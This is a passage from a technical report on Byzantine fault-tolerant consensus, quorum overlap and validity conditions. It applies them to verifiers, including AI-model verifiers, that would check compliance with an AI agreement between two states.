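Cachin and Tackmann prove that suitable quorums exist exactly when B3 holds. The argument again depends on how the quorums overlap. The first participant's quorum leaves out F₁ and the second's leaves out F₂. If F₃ contained everyone in both quorums, both participants' lists would allow for all of them being faulty, which could leave nobody reliable to keep the two participants' decisions consistent.

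Now let A and B each trust their own verifier. A's list says that B's verifier may be faulty together with up to k neutrals, and B's list says the same about A's. Each neutral allows for either rival cheating, together with up to k other neutrals. For the pair A and B, the three sets in the condition are:

- from A's list, B's verifier and k neutrals;
- from B's list, A's verifier and k neutrals;
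- from what both lists allow for, up to k neutrals and neither rival.

If all these neutrals are different, the sets cover A, B and 3k neutrals, so m must again be at least 3k + 1. The other pairs require no more. With separate lists, no state has to treat its own verifier as suspect, but the states still have to find the same number of neutrals.

The states may also disagree about which neutrals are suspect. Suppose there are two neutrals, M and N, and A believes that B might control M, while B believes that A might control N. A's list then contains the set {B, M} and B's contains {A, N}. These two sets already cover all four verifiers, so B3 fails whatever the third set is. If A and N report "violation" while B and M report "compliant", each state sees the split it feared. Signatures do not help, because if A ran N's software as well as its own and B ran M's, the group would amount to two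 parties that distrust each other. Damgård and colleagues use the same reduction in their proofs.

Adding a fifth verifier that is on nobody's list would satisfy the condition. But it would be the only member common to both camps' quorums, so the group would depend on it completely.

### Do private lists make consensus possible more often?

Private lists can allow for more combinations of faults than any shared list. For some years, nobody knew how much participants could accomplish in the extra cases. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, July 2026) settled the question for consensus. It proved that in any failure scenario where private lists make consensus possible, a suitable shared list does too.

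The proof uses a measure called depth, which describes how far a participant can rely on its quorums in a particular failure. Every correct participant has at least depth 0. It has depth 1 if one of its quorums contains only correct participants, depth 2 if one of its quorums contains only participants of depth 1 or more, and so on. With a shared list, all correct participants have unlimited depth if the list allows for the actual faults, and depth 0 if it does not.

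Suppose A distrusts B's verifier, B distrusts N, and N's operator distrusts A's verifier. Each allows for a fault in the one it distrusts and nowhere else. These three lists satisfy B3, though no shared list for three participants could allow for a fault in any one of them. Now B's verifier turns out to be faulty:

- **A's verifier has depth 1.** Its quorum consists of itself and N, and both are correct.
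- **N has depth 0.** Its quorum consists of itself and B's verifier, which is faulty.
- **A's verifier cannot reach depth 2.** It would need N to have depth 1.

Consensus requires a depth of at least 2, and no participant has that. The lists allowed for the fault, but A's verifier and N are still not guaranteed to reach a decision.

In a larger example from Amores-Sesar and colleagues, the lists of five participants allow for three of them failing at once. When those three fail, the two survivors have depths of 1 and 0. The only faults that leave anyone at depth 2 are those in which one of two particular participants fails alone, and an ordinary protocol requiring four matching statements out of five could handle either.

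Their method for building the shared list starts from any participant's quorum and replaces each member with one of that member's own quorums. Every combination this produces becomes a shared quorum. If the private lists satisfy B3, the shared list satisfies Q3 and tolerates every failure that leaves at least one participant at depth 2. In the example of A, B and N, each replacement produces the whole group, so the only shared quorum is all three verifiers, which tolerates no faults.

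The shared list can even be the better choice, because every correct participant gets a result, including those whose own lists were mistaken, while a protocol for private lists guarantees no result to participants without enough depth. The best protocol so far for consensus with private lists and no deadlines, from *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025), guarantees a decision only to participants of depth 10 or more. Whether depth 2 is enough is an open question.

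Earlier protocols required a "guild", a set of wise participants that contains a quorum for each of its members. The 2025 paper shows that whenever a guild exists, the participants could have used a shared list without any of them being worse off. A guild exists in the example with A, B and 3k + 1 neutrals because, whichever rival cheats, every correct participant's list allows for it.

Both papers assume that messages are unsigned and have no deadlines. Damgård and colleagues found that private lists do have an advantage in networks with reliable deadlines, as long as the participants have no common set of public keys. B3 is then enough for a broadcast that works for every wise recipient, whoever sends it. The circle of distrust among A, B and N meets B3. But if one of the three is faulty, only one correct participant is wise, so guaranteeing that wise participants agree does not prevent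 any disagreement. The advantage also disappears once the participants have common public keys, and A and B would almost certainly use signatures. With common keys, participants can do no more with private lists than with one shared list that merges them all.

### Publishing the lists

The participants have to know one another's private lists to build the shared one. Damgård and colleagues see no problem with making the private lists public, since even a group that wanted a single list would have to discuss its beliefs openly. States might find this harder, because A would have to name the neutral countries it thinks B could bribe or coerce.

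Malkhi and Reiter also object on security grounds that an attacker who sees the list of failures a system can survive learns which failures it cannot. They describe a way to store data without revealing the list to the people who read the data, but it takes at least 5f servers to tolerate f faults.

If the lists stay private, a participant can lie about its own or describe it differently to different people. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether a group could still build the shared list in that case. A and B could prevent conflicting descriptions by printing every list in the agreement, but a state could still exaggerate its distrust. If it wanted no joint verdicts, it could claim to suspect so many neutrals that B3 failed.

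### What private lists are good for

Private lists do help with tasks that require only depth 1. The main example is consistent broadcast, which stops a sender from getting different recipients to accept different messages. Typically, the sender gives its message to everyone, and each recipient repeats the first version it receives to all the others. A participant accepts a version once every member of one of its quorums has repeated it. Any two wise participants' quorums share a correct member, which repeats only one version, so the two participants cannot accept different versions.

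In consistent broadcast, every wise participant eventually accepts a correct sender's message. If the sender is faulty, some may accept a message while others wait forever. Consensus does not allow that, but several digital payment systems use consistent broadcast where they don't need consensus. A and B could use it to publish signed sensor readings or each verifier's separate verdict. If A and N were both wise, B's verifier could not get A to accept "violation" and N to accept "compliant". Consistent broadcast would not combine the verifiers' verdicts into one.

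Cachin and Tackmann also show how participants with private lists can keep a shared record that one of them writes and the others read, though it works reliably only between wise participants. In one of their examples, two of the five participants, 2 and 4, are faulty. Participant 1 is naïve, because it allowed for only one fault. It writes a new entry and receives confirmation from everyone except participant 3, which is enough by participant 1's own standard. Participant 3 is wise, and its list lets it rely on replies from itself, 2 and 4. When it reads the record, its own copy still has the old entry, and 2 and 4 also send the old one, so it accepts an outdated entry. Checking signatures would not reveal the problem, because the old entry is genuine.

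### Stellar and the XRP Ledger

Two cryptocurrency networks, Stellar and the XRP Ledger, let participants choose whom to trust. Both were designed for open membership, so no authority could give everyone a fixed list of members.

On Stellar, each participant names one or more "quorum slices", groups whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set of participants that contains a slice for each of its members, so quorums result from the participants' separate choices. Cachin and Tackmann stress that Stellar's model differs from their own, and that its quorums do not become ordinary Byzantine quorums even if every participant chooses the same slices.

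When verifiers choose separately whom to wait for, their quorums may not overlap. Suppose A's verifier waits for N, while N and M wait for each other. B's verifier waits for L, which waits for nobody. A, M and N then form one quorum, and B and L form another. The two groups could close the same case with opposite verdicts, even if every verifier were correct and every message arrived. Stellar sets no fixed percentage by which slices must overlap, but any two quorums must share correct members. A participant that knows only its own slices cannot check whether they do. According to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, protocols of this kind commonly assume that quorums overlap and guarantee nothing if they don't.

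On the XRP Ledger, each validator, as the network calls the computers that vote, keeps a single Unique Node List. It names the validators that the owner believes will not conspire to defraud it, and the validator counts only their votes. Estimates of how far two lists must overlap rose steeply as researchers examined the protocol. The figures that Cachin and Tackmann collected in 2019 all assume that fewer than a fifth of the validators on any list are faulty:

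| Source of the estimate | Overlap required | Shared names on two lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early descriptions of the protocol | at least 20% | 4 |
| Armknecht and colleagues | more than 40% | 9 |
| Chase and MacBrough | at least 90% | 18 |

These figures concern safety, meaning that validators do not accept conflicting results. Chase and MacBrough also found an example where the network could stop making progress even though two validators' lists overlapped by 99%. Cachin and Tackmann conclude that the protocol at the time could get stuck unless everyone used the same list.

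In practice, the company Ripple published a recommended list. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) observe in *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)* that relying on one organisation's recommendation brings back some centralisation. They also warn that a standard protocol may not work with private lists. When they used such lists in a common three-round method for collecting everyone's inputs, it no longer ensured that the participants shared enough inputs.

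An overlap of 90% would leave A and B little room to choose separately. If each state listed ten verifiers, nine would have to appear on both lists. The states would have to negotiate those nine, and each could choose at most one verifier on its own.

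## Does agreement make a verdict true?

The protocols described so far make the verifiers' decisions match, but a shared decision can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from leading the loyal generals into a bad plan. They did not try to formalise this goal, which they found hard because it requires defining a bad plan precisely. Later in the paper, when discussing how to build reliable computers, they note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values. A solution to the generals' problem then guarantees only that every processor uses the same values.

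Under an AI agreement, the accused state often owns the input device. Suppose B's data centre must send a log of its work to four verifiers: A's, B's, N and M. The data centre is the commander, and the verifiers are the lieutenants. IC1 then requires all correct verifiers to use the same log, and IC2 requires them to use the log the data centre sent if the data centre is honest.

### Different logs and false logs

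B could show the verifiers different logs. It might tell A's verifier that a block of chips was idle and tell N that the block was running a permitted model. To resolve the conflict, each verifier takes the log it received as its input, and the four run a consensus protocol for f = 1. They then all accept the same log or an agreed default, even if B's own verifier helps with the deception. If B signed the logs, the verifiers can also prove that B sent conflicting ones.

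B could also send all four verifiers the same false log. Suppose the log shows the chips as idle in a week when they trained a forbidden model, and nothing in it looks wrong. All four verifiers report "compliant", and the protocol satisfies agreement, validity and termination. Validity even requires this wrong result, because the protocol must adopt a verdict that every correct participant holds. Using four hundred verifiers would not help, since they would all rely on the same log from B.

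Requiring B to give every verifier the same log still has some value. Suppose B has rigged the power meter that A's verifier reads to show 5 megawatts, while N reads heat sensors that correctly indicate 20. B would like to give A's verifier a log of light use and N a log of heavy but permitted use. If both must receive the same log, it will conflict with at least one of the instruments.

### What extra sensors add

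The number of sensors needed does not depend on the number of verifiers. Seven verifiers that read one meter can tolerate two lying verifiers but not a false reading from the meter. As with verifiers that report to a trusted reader, outvoting s false sensors takes 2s + 1 sensors in total. The median then stays within the range of the accurate readings.

A and B would therefore need three sensors and four verifiers to tolerate one false sensor and one faulty verifier. The verifiers would agree on what each sensor reported and then take the median. If a rigged sensor reports 6 megawatts and the other two report 19 and 20, every correct verifier adopts 19.

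An honest sensor can cause disagreement too. If a job starts while the verifiers are reading the meter, A's verifier may record 12 megawatts and N may record 15. Lamport and colleagues note that if their algorithms use medians instead of majorities, correct participants obtain a value within the range of the sensor's readings.

Three sensors offer this protection only if no single party can falsify two of them. If B wrote the software for two, it can set the median. Instruments of different kinds are harder to falsify together, but readings in megawatts, degrees and network packets have no common median until someone converts each into an estimate of computing, and A and B might disagree about the conversion.

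### Validity conditions, from weak to strong

*On the Validity of Consensus* defines a validity condition as a rule that gives the acceptable decisions for each possible set of correct participants and their inputs. The rule does not depend on what B's chips did, so no validity condition can require the verdict to be true. A condition can only limit how far faulty participants pull the decision away from the correct participants' inputs.

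Suppose B's verifier is the only faulty participant of the four. Weak validity restricts the outcome only when every participant is correct and all have the same input, so it allows the group to decide "compliant" even if A's verifier, N and M all report "violation".

The running example has so far used strong validity, which requires "violation" here. Strong validity also ensures that some correct verifier supports the result, but only when there are just two possible verdicts. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of participants who must agree on a room's temperature. Because the correct participants' measurements differ slightly, strong validity lets the group adopt a temperature that a faulty participant made up. Likewise, if the three correct verifiers estimate a cluster's computing at 98, 100 and 101 units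 and B's verifier says 10, the group may settle on 10.

Intrusion tolerance closes this gap by allowing only a correct participant's value or an agreed "no verdict". For a single number, convex validity instead requires a result within the range of the correct inputs, here 98 to 101. *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (2026) describes such a decision as one that can be explained as a "mixture" of honest views. Stricter conditions require a result close to the median of the correct inputs.

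Convex validity suits quantities but not categories. Suppose A and B numbered their verdicts 1 for "compliant", 2 for "undeclared chips" and 3 for "excess training". If some correct verifiers submitted 1 and others 3, convex validity would allow 2, an accusation that none of them had made. Correct-proposal validity rules this out by requiring the decision to be a correct verifier's input.

One correct supporter is enough to meet that condition, however many others disagree. Under differential validity, which Cachin, Mićić and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quick Order Fairness*, no other value may have more than δ more correct supporters than the winning one. They cite a proof by Fitzi and Garay that, without deadlines, δ cannot be less than 2f.

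Some protocols guarantee that a verdict wins if it leads by more than 2f among the correct verifiers, where f is the number of faulty verifiers the group is designed to tolerate. With two possible verdicts, this adds nothing to strong validity in a group of the minimum size, 3f + 1. Such a group may have only 2f + 1 correct members, so one verdict can lead by more than 2f only if they are unanimous. If a group of seven is designed to tolerate one faulty verifier and has one, a 5–1 split among the six correct verifiers must go to the majority, but a 4–2 split could go either way. Castro and Liskov advised against running more than 3f + 1 copies of a service, but correct copies give the same answer, while verifiers that can honestly disagree have a reason to exceed the minimum.

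Authors use these names differently. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026), for instance, uses "strong validity" for what this report calls correct-proposal validity, so A and B would need to write out the condition they mean.

### Why small groups can meet only trivial conditions

If messages may be late, weakening the validity condition does not help a group of 3f or fewer participants. The theorem mentioned earlier from *On the Validity of Consensus* shows that such a group can satisfy only trivial conditions, under which one particular decision is acceptable whatever the correct participants' inputs are.

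The proof shows that the evidence cannot be allowed to matter. For three verifiers and one fault, it goes as follows:

1. B's verifier has crashed. A's verifier and N hold certain verdicts and reach some decision, say "no verdict".
2. A's verifier has crashed instead, and B's verifier and N hold any verdicts at all. They must also decide "no verdict". Otherwise, a faulty N could make two correct verifiers decide differently, as in the earlier proof for partial synchrony.
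3. Nobody is faulty, but messages from A's verifier are late. The other two cannot tell this from a crash, so they again decide "no verdict", whatever the three verifiers hold.

Faulty verifiers can also imitate correct ones, so the result holds in every other case. All three verifiers might have clear evidence of a violation and still record "no verdict".

Weaker conditions help if signatures are available and messages always meet their deadlines. Weak validity is then possible with any number f of faulty participants below the total n, while Civit and colleagues show that strong validity needs more than 2f participants. Four verifiers could therefore meet weak validity even if three of them lied. But Constantinescu and colleagues found that if the protocol must also work during a network outage in which every verifier is honest, the four can tolerate only one liar when the network is running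 normally.

A protocol that has to work both when messages are on time and when they are not generally needs n > 2s + a, where n is the number of verifiers, s is the number of faults it must survive when messages are on time, and a is the number it must survive when they are not. Without signatures, n must exceed 3s to guarantee any non-trivial condition on the verdict, even if the network is always reliable and the protocol makes random choices.

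### More possible verdicts need more verifiers

A and B might want more possible verdicts than "compliant" and "violation". Neiger showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (1993) that if the decision must be some correct participant's input, the number of participants that must stay correct depends on the number of possible values. Fitzi and Garay called this requirement strong consensus in *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003). According to Cachin and colleagues, Fitzi and Garay proved that it requires n > mf for m possible values. Combined with the 3f + 1 rule, this gives n > max(3, m) · f.

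Suppose the possible verdicts are "compliant", "excess training", "undeclared chips", "altered records" and "insufficient evidence", and one verifier may be faulty. Five verifiers could each report a different verdict, and the one chosen may have been reported only by the faulty verifier.

With six verifiers, at least two must report the same verdict, and at least one of those two is correct. If all messages arrive on time, the verifiers can draw up identical lists of six reports and choose the most common verdict, using a rule agreed in advance to break ties.

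Without deadlines, six verifiers are not enough. Each can count on only five reports, because the sixth might never come, and those five might all differ. With seven verifiers, each can count on six. In general, the group can count on n − f reports and needs more than mf of them, so n must be greater than (m + 1)f.

A group could avoid the extra verifiers by accepting "no verdict" whenever too few reports match. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, trace this kind of fallback to work on a spaceship cockpit with four sensors, one of which might be broken. They call it useless for blockchains, which make no progress when the outcome is blank. The fallback would be more useful to A and B if a blank outcome automatically triggered an inspection.

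The group could also use a randomized protocol. Goren and colleagues designed one for 3f + 1 participants that never returns a blank and needs no deadlines. If one of four verifiers is a liar and the four do not agree closely enough to determine the result, the protocol returns an honest verifier's input with a probability of at least two thirds. They prove that no protocol of this kind can guarantee more. B would find it hard to accept up to a one-in-three chance that the group adopts an accusation only the liar made.

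If the verifiers vote separately on excess training, undeclared chips and altered records, they can reach a verdict of "compliant" even when every correct verifier has found a violation. Suppose A's verifier finds only excess training, N finds only undeclared chips, M finds only altered records, and B's faulty verifier denies everything. Each accusation loses by three votes to one, so the combined result is "compliant".

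### Verdicts made of several scores

The same thing can happen with numbers. In an example from Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, three correct participants each hold three probabilities, and a fourth participant is faulty. For A and B, these could be the probabilities that a cluster was idle, ran permitted models or trained a forbidden one:

| Correct verifier | Idle | Permitted models | Forbidden training |
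|---|---|---|---|
| A's verifier | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| N | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| M | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

If the group agrees on each column separately, it may settle on 1/6 for all three. Each figure is within the range of the correct answers for its column, which satisfies what *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) calls box validity. But the three probabilities add up to 1/2, when they should add up to 1 because they are meant to cover every possibility.

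Convex validity for the whole list prevents this. The decision must be a weighted average of the correct participants' complete lists, so its probabilities always add up to one. Vaidya and Garg proved that, under this rule, exact agreement on d scores requires at least (d + 1)f + 1 or 3f + 1 participants, whichever is larger, if deadlines are reliable. Without deadlines, even approximate agreement requires at least (d + 2)f + 1.

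Their argument for f = 1 can be followed with three scores between 0 and 1, for excess training, undeclared chips and altered records. Four verifiers report these scores:

- A's verifier: (1, 0, 0)
- B's verifier: (0, 1, 0)
- N: (0, 0, 1)
- M: (0, 0, 0)

Any one of the four verifiers may be faulty, so whichever list is left out, the decision has to be a weighted average of the other three. Without A's verifier, every score for excess training is 0, so the decision's score for it must also be 0. Leaving out only B's verifier, or only N, likewise forces one of the other two scores to 0. But if M is left out, the scores in any weighted average of the remaining lists add up to 1, so no decision can satisfy all four requirements.

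Tverberg's theorem in geometry guarantees that a suitable decision exists if there is a fifth verifier. Once the correct verifiers hold the same five lists, each can find the same decision by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

The three probabilities in the earlier example add up to one, so any two of them determine the third, and d is 2 rather than 3. Four verifiers are therefore enough when deadlines hold, but they still have to treat the two numbers as a pair.

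The table combines these bounds with those for lists of possible verdicts. Choosing among m verdicts requires as many verifiers as agreeing on m − 1 scores. The figures for the case without deadlines assume that the verifiers make random choices or, for scores, accept approximate agreement.

| Possible verdicts | Or number of scores | f = 1, reliable deadlines | f = 1, no deadlines | f = 2, reliable deadlines | f = 2, no deadlines |
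|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 23 |

Signatures reduce the requirement only in the top row, where it falls to 2f + 1 if deadlines are reliable. In the other rows, liars can defeat a smaller group just by misreporting their own findings.

Under a looser condition, the number of participants needed no longer depends on the number of scores. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) treats each participant's list of scores as a point in space and uses the smallest ball that contains all the correct participants' points. Its algorithm keeps every correct participant's result within about 2.45 radii of the ball's centre. With reliable deadlines, it needs only 3f + 1 participants. Another version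 works without deadlines but needs 4f + 1 participants, and the factor rises to about 6.3.

For nine scores and one possible liar, this reduces the group from eleven verifiers to four, as long as deadlines hold. The result will be reasonable if the correct verifiers nearly agree. If their scores are far apart, it may be a combination that none of them would accept, such as probabilities that do not add up to one. The verifiers' results are also only approximately equal, so two could fall on opposite sides of a penalty threshold.

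### Verdicts that carry their own proof

In 2001, Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup introduced external validity, which requires participants to decide only on a value that passes a test they all know and can run. This condition does not depend on what the correct participants propose. A proposed value can include a proof for the test to check. A blockchain might use the test to reject payments that spend the same money twice. Cachin and colleagues note in *Quick Order Fairness* that protocols such as PBFT can easily add this condition by having each participant test every proposal. The group can therefore stay at 3f + 1 participants however many values are possible.

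A and B could require proof with every finding of "violation", such as two contradictory logs for the same hour that both carry B's signature. A's verifier could not fabricate this proof without B's key. A single honest verifier that found the two logs could convince all the others, and a tribunal could check the same logs again years later. This removes the main danger of the "either" rule, under which one dishonest verifier could convict B at will.

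External validity does not determine which valid value the group adopts. Goren and colleagues point out that the group may adopt a malicious participant's value even when all the honest participants propose a single different value. Suppose N, M and A's verifier propose a proven case of excess training, while B's verifier proposes a proven case of late log filing. Both pass the test, and the group may record only the late log. A and B could avoid this by letting the verifiers record every proven finding instead of choosing one.

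Compliance is also much harder to prove than a violation. One contradiction shows that something is wrong, whereas "compliant" means that nothing forbidden happened all month, including in places that no record covers. That verdict would rarely pass if it required complete proof, but B's verifier could propose it every time if it required none. The states could instead use a weaker verdict, "no violation proved", and allow it only when a fixed list of checks had produced no contradiction.

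### Which evidence can everyone check?

Most evidence in an AI agreement has one part that a shared test could settle and another that requires judgement:

| Evidence | What everyone could test | What requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two logs signed by B for the same hour | Whether the signatures are valid and the logs differ | Whether the difference was deliberate |
| Data that B opens after committing to them | Whether the fingerprints match | Whether the data were true when B committed to them |
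| A declared training step | Whether rerunning it gives the declared result, within an agreed tolerance | Whether B left other steps undeclared |
| Declared computing for each run | Whether any total exceeds the limit | Whether two related runs should count as one |
| A recording of a chip's supply current | Whether an agreed program flags it | Whether the flag indicates training or an unusual permitted job |
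| A satellite image or a whistleblower's report | At most, who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it | What the building is for, or whether the person is telling the truth |

Secrecy limits what the verifiers can check for themselves. They can compare fingerprints without seeing the data, but rerunning a training step requires the model and the training data, which B will want to protect. If the rerun happens inside a secured facility and only the result comes out, the verifiers are relying on the facility's report. The facility then becomes another source that could give them all the same false input. A cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, similar to the one Anthropic has described for AI models' responses, might let the verifiers check more for themselves.

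A and B could move some questions from the right-hand column to the middle one by deciding the answers in advance. They might agree that any two runs that start from the same model count as one, or that a certain number of flagged recordings in a month triggers an inspection. Correct verifiers would then reach the same result from the same evidence, so any verifier that dissented would be faulty. The states would still have to argue over where to draw each line, and B would know exactly how close a run could come without crossing it.

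## What changes when the verifiers are AI models?

Replicated systems such as PBFT rely on every correct copy computing the same output from the same input. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that this assumption lets designers separate the ordering of instructions from their execution. The protocol has to settle only the order, because correct copies that execute the same instructions in the same order will produce the same result.

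A language model that judges evidence breaks this assumption, because its output is usually generated partly at random. The experiments behind *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) ran several models five times on each of about 750 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, and GPT-5 in 61.4%. The scenarios were games rather than judgements of evidence, but A's verifier could similarly give different verdicts on the same evidence without anyone tampering with it.

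Removing the randomness would make copies of one model more consistent, but A and B would probably run different models, which can reach different verdicts on the same log even when both follow the protocol. A dissenting verdict would then no longer prove a fault, and even a unanimous verdict could be wrong, because all the models may have made the same mistake.

### Honest verifiers that sign a false verdict

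He and Yu model a group that votes on one proposed finding at a time, such as "B's cluster was compliant in June". Every verifier receives the same evidence, then endorses the finding, rejects it or abstains, and signs its answer. The finding becomes official when q different verifiers have endorsed it. He and Yu call those q signatures a certificate.

As usual, up to f verifiers may be Byzantine. The others answer in the required form and never sign two conflicting statements. He and Yu call them honest in this sense only, since an honest verifier may still misjudge the evidence. They call such a mistake an epistemic fault, and they give the group two separate allowances for it:

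- **e** covers shared false endorsement. It limits how many honest verifiers endorse the same false finding.
- **u** covers unusable votes. It limits how many honest verifiers fail to support a true finding, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or answer in a form the others cannot count.

Either limit can be exceeded. The designers choose a small probability, say 1%, and set e to the smallest number that false endorsements have at most that probability of exceeding. They set u in the same way. Byzantine verifiers count towards f, not e or u.

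He and Yu prove that counting votes can never by itself guarantee a true result. Take any set of signed votes that a rule would accept as proof that B complied. The same verifiers could have signed the same votes if B had instead hidden a training run well enough. The rule would accept the finding in both cases because the votes are identical. Requiring unanimity would not help, because the votes could be unanimous in both cases.

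The group therefore needs something besides votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a deterministic test of the finding, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that justifies it, or a justified limit on how many honest verifiers will endorse the same falsehood. A and B could use a deterministic test if the evidence were two contradictory logs that B had signed. For evidence that requires judgement, they would probably have to rely on the limit, e.

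Another theorem concerns copies of one model. Suppose a group has nine honest verifiers, each of which wrongly endorses 10% of false findings, and one Byzantine verifier that endorses them all. If a certificate requires six endorsements, a false finding is certified when at least five honest verifiers err. This happens for about one in 1,100 false findings if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if the nine are copies that always err together. Requiring eight endorsements cuts the risk for independent verifiers to about three in a million, but leaves it at one in ten for the copies.

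Suppose there is a probability p that some event, such as a misleading log, fools all copies of a model at once. If there are enough copies to certify a finding by themselves, the risk of a false certificate is at least p, no matter how many more copies the group adds.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee independence. He and Yu note that such models may share training data, tools or sources of evidence, and that one poisoned source can mislead them all. They compare this with the 1980s hope that separately written versions of a program would fail at different times. Knight and Leveson tested that idea in 1986 and found the versions could fail together.

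### How many endorsements should a finding need?

The number q has to meet three conditions, where n is the number of verifiers:

- **q > f + e** keeps false findings out. The Byzantine verifiers and the mistaken honest ones together cannot reach q.
- **q > (n + f)/2** prevents two conflicting certificates. It ensures that any two certificates share an honest signer, as with ordinary quorums.
- **q ≤ n − f − u** lets true findings through, even if the Byzantine verifiers refuse to sign.

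If e and u are both zero and n is 3f + 1, the only q that works is 2f + 1, the ordinary quorum. The second condition does not involve e because a verifier that is merely mistaken sends everyone the same message.

A group of ten verifiers that allows for one Byzantine and one unusable vote needs at least six endorsements to prevent conflicts, and it can count on no more than eight. The table shows what happens as e rises.

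| Shared false endorsements (e) | Endorsements needed to keep out falsehoods | Endorsements needed to prevent conflicts | Endorsements the group can count on | Values of q that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | None |

Up to e = 4, shared error doesn't raise the number of endorsements needed, because the rule against conflicting certificates already requires six. At e = 7, the group would need nine endorsements but can count on only eight. A larger u lowers the limit on e. With u = 3, q = 6 is the only option left, and it fails once e reaches 5.

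With e = 6 and q = 8, six mistaken verifiers and one liar give a false finding seven endorsements, one short of the eight needed to certify it. The three verifiers that judged correctly are too few to certify the truth, so the group records nothing. He and Yu say that a missing certificate must not count as evidence against the finding, so a failed vote on "violation" would not clear B. They say the group should abstain or pass the case to people.

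A more cautious approach treats every mistaken verifier as Byzantine, which requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. Ten verifiers with f = 1 could then tolerate only two shared mistakes instead of six.

The familiar minimum of four verifiers is enough only if all three honest models endorse every true finding. With four verifiers and f = 1, q must be exactly 3 and u must be zero, so a true finding fails if B's verifier refuses to sign and one honest model gives an unsure verdict. Allowing for one unusable vote takes six verifiers, with q = 4 and at most two shared false endorsements.

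### How large is the shared error?

He and Yu have not measured e. Their only figures come from an invented example with seven verifiers, one of them Byzantine. They suppose that seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, which would require seven endorsements when the group can count on only four. In the same example, a group drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and can work with q = 5. They propose to test whether real variety reduces e by that much.

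To measure shared errors, the designers collect cases with known answers, run the whole group on them and count how many honest verifiers endorse each false finding. Measuring each model's error rate and how often pairs of models err together is not enough, because two groups can match on both figures and still differ greatly in how often most of their members make the same mistake.

This measurement would be hard for A and B to do well. They would need many realistic violations with undisputed answers, and B could study the test cases and then cheat in a way they did not cover. He and Yu warn that average performance on routine cases is weak evidence of performance on cases an adversary has picked. The samples must also be large, because even if a group stayed within its allowance in all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Updating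 a model invalidates the result, so He and Yu suggest that each measurement typically expire after 30 days.

In one example from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), eight honest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba gave each of ten answers to the same question a score out of 100. Five of the eight, including at least one from each company, gave 80 or more to the same wrong answer. Only two gave 80 or more to one of the correct answers. If a score of 80 or more counted as an endorsement, a group that added one Byzantine verifier and allowed for this many honest errors would have to require at least seven endorsements, because the Byzantine verifier could join five honest ones in endorsing a false claim. The group could count on only two endorsements for a true claim.

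A single question cannot determine e or u for a whole class of cases, and newer models may do better. But in this example, models from four rival companies made the same mistake. He and Yu also cite a finding by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that when models' errors are correlated, the answers from polling them can be no more truthful than the answer from asking once.

### Can models reach agreement by talking?

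The results so far assume that the verifiers carry out the voting protocol correctly. In several experiments, language models have instead tried to reach agreement in conversation, without a program to enforce the steps.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran such a test at ETH Zurich. Each model started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, read their proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus if all the honest models then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No model had a reason to prefer one number to another.

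Of 600 runs without any saboteur, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious participants might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and made agreement take about twice as long.

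Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest copies of the larger model. Even one sharply reduced the success rate, although the simulator prevented saboteurs from equivocating by making them send everyone the same message. The groups rarely settled on a bad number, and most failures were runs that never finished. A stalled group would benefit B if B's cluster could keep running until there was a verdict.

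These were small open models, and the task is trivial for ordinary software. If no participant is faulty, a program can solve it in one round by having everyone adopt the lowest number proposed. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures with a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, in groups well above the 3f + 1 minimum. They stress that this does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that a model following written instructions will carry it out.

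Stronger models are much better at reaching agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 copies of a model in a network and asked them to agree unanimously on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half would earn more if the group chose red and half if it chose blue, but none would earn anything without agreement. Each copy could see only its neighbours' choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games across the six set-ups it played. In the same set-ups, six older open models together reached agreement in only 2 of 1,080 games.

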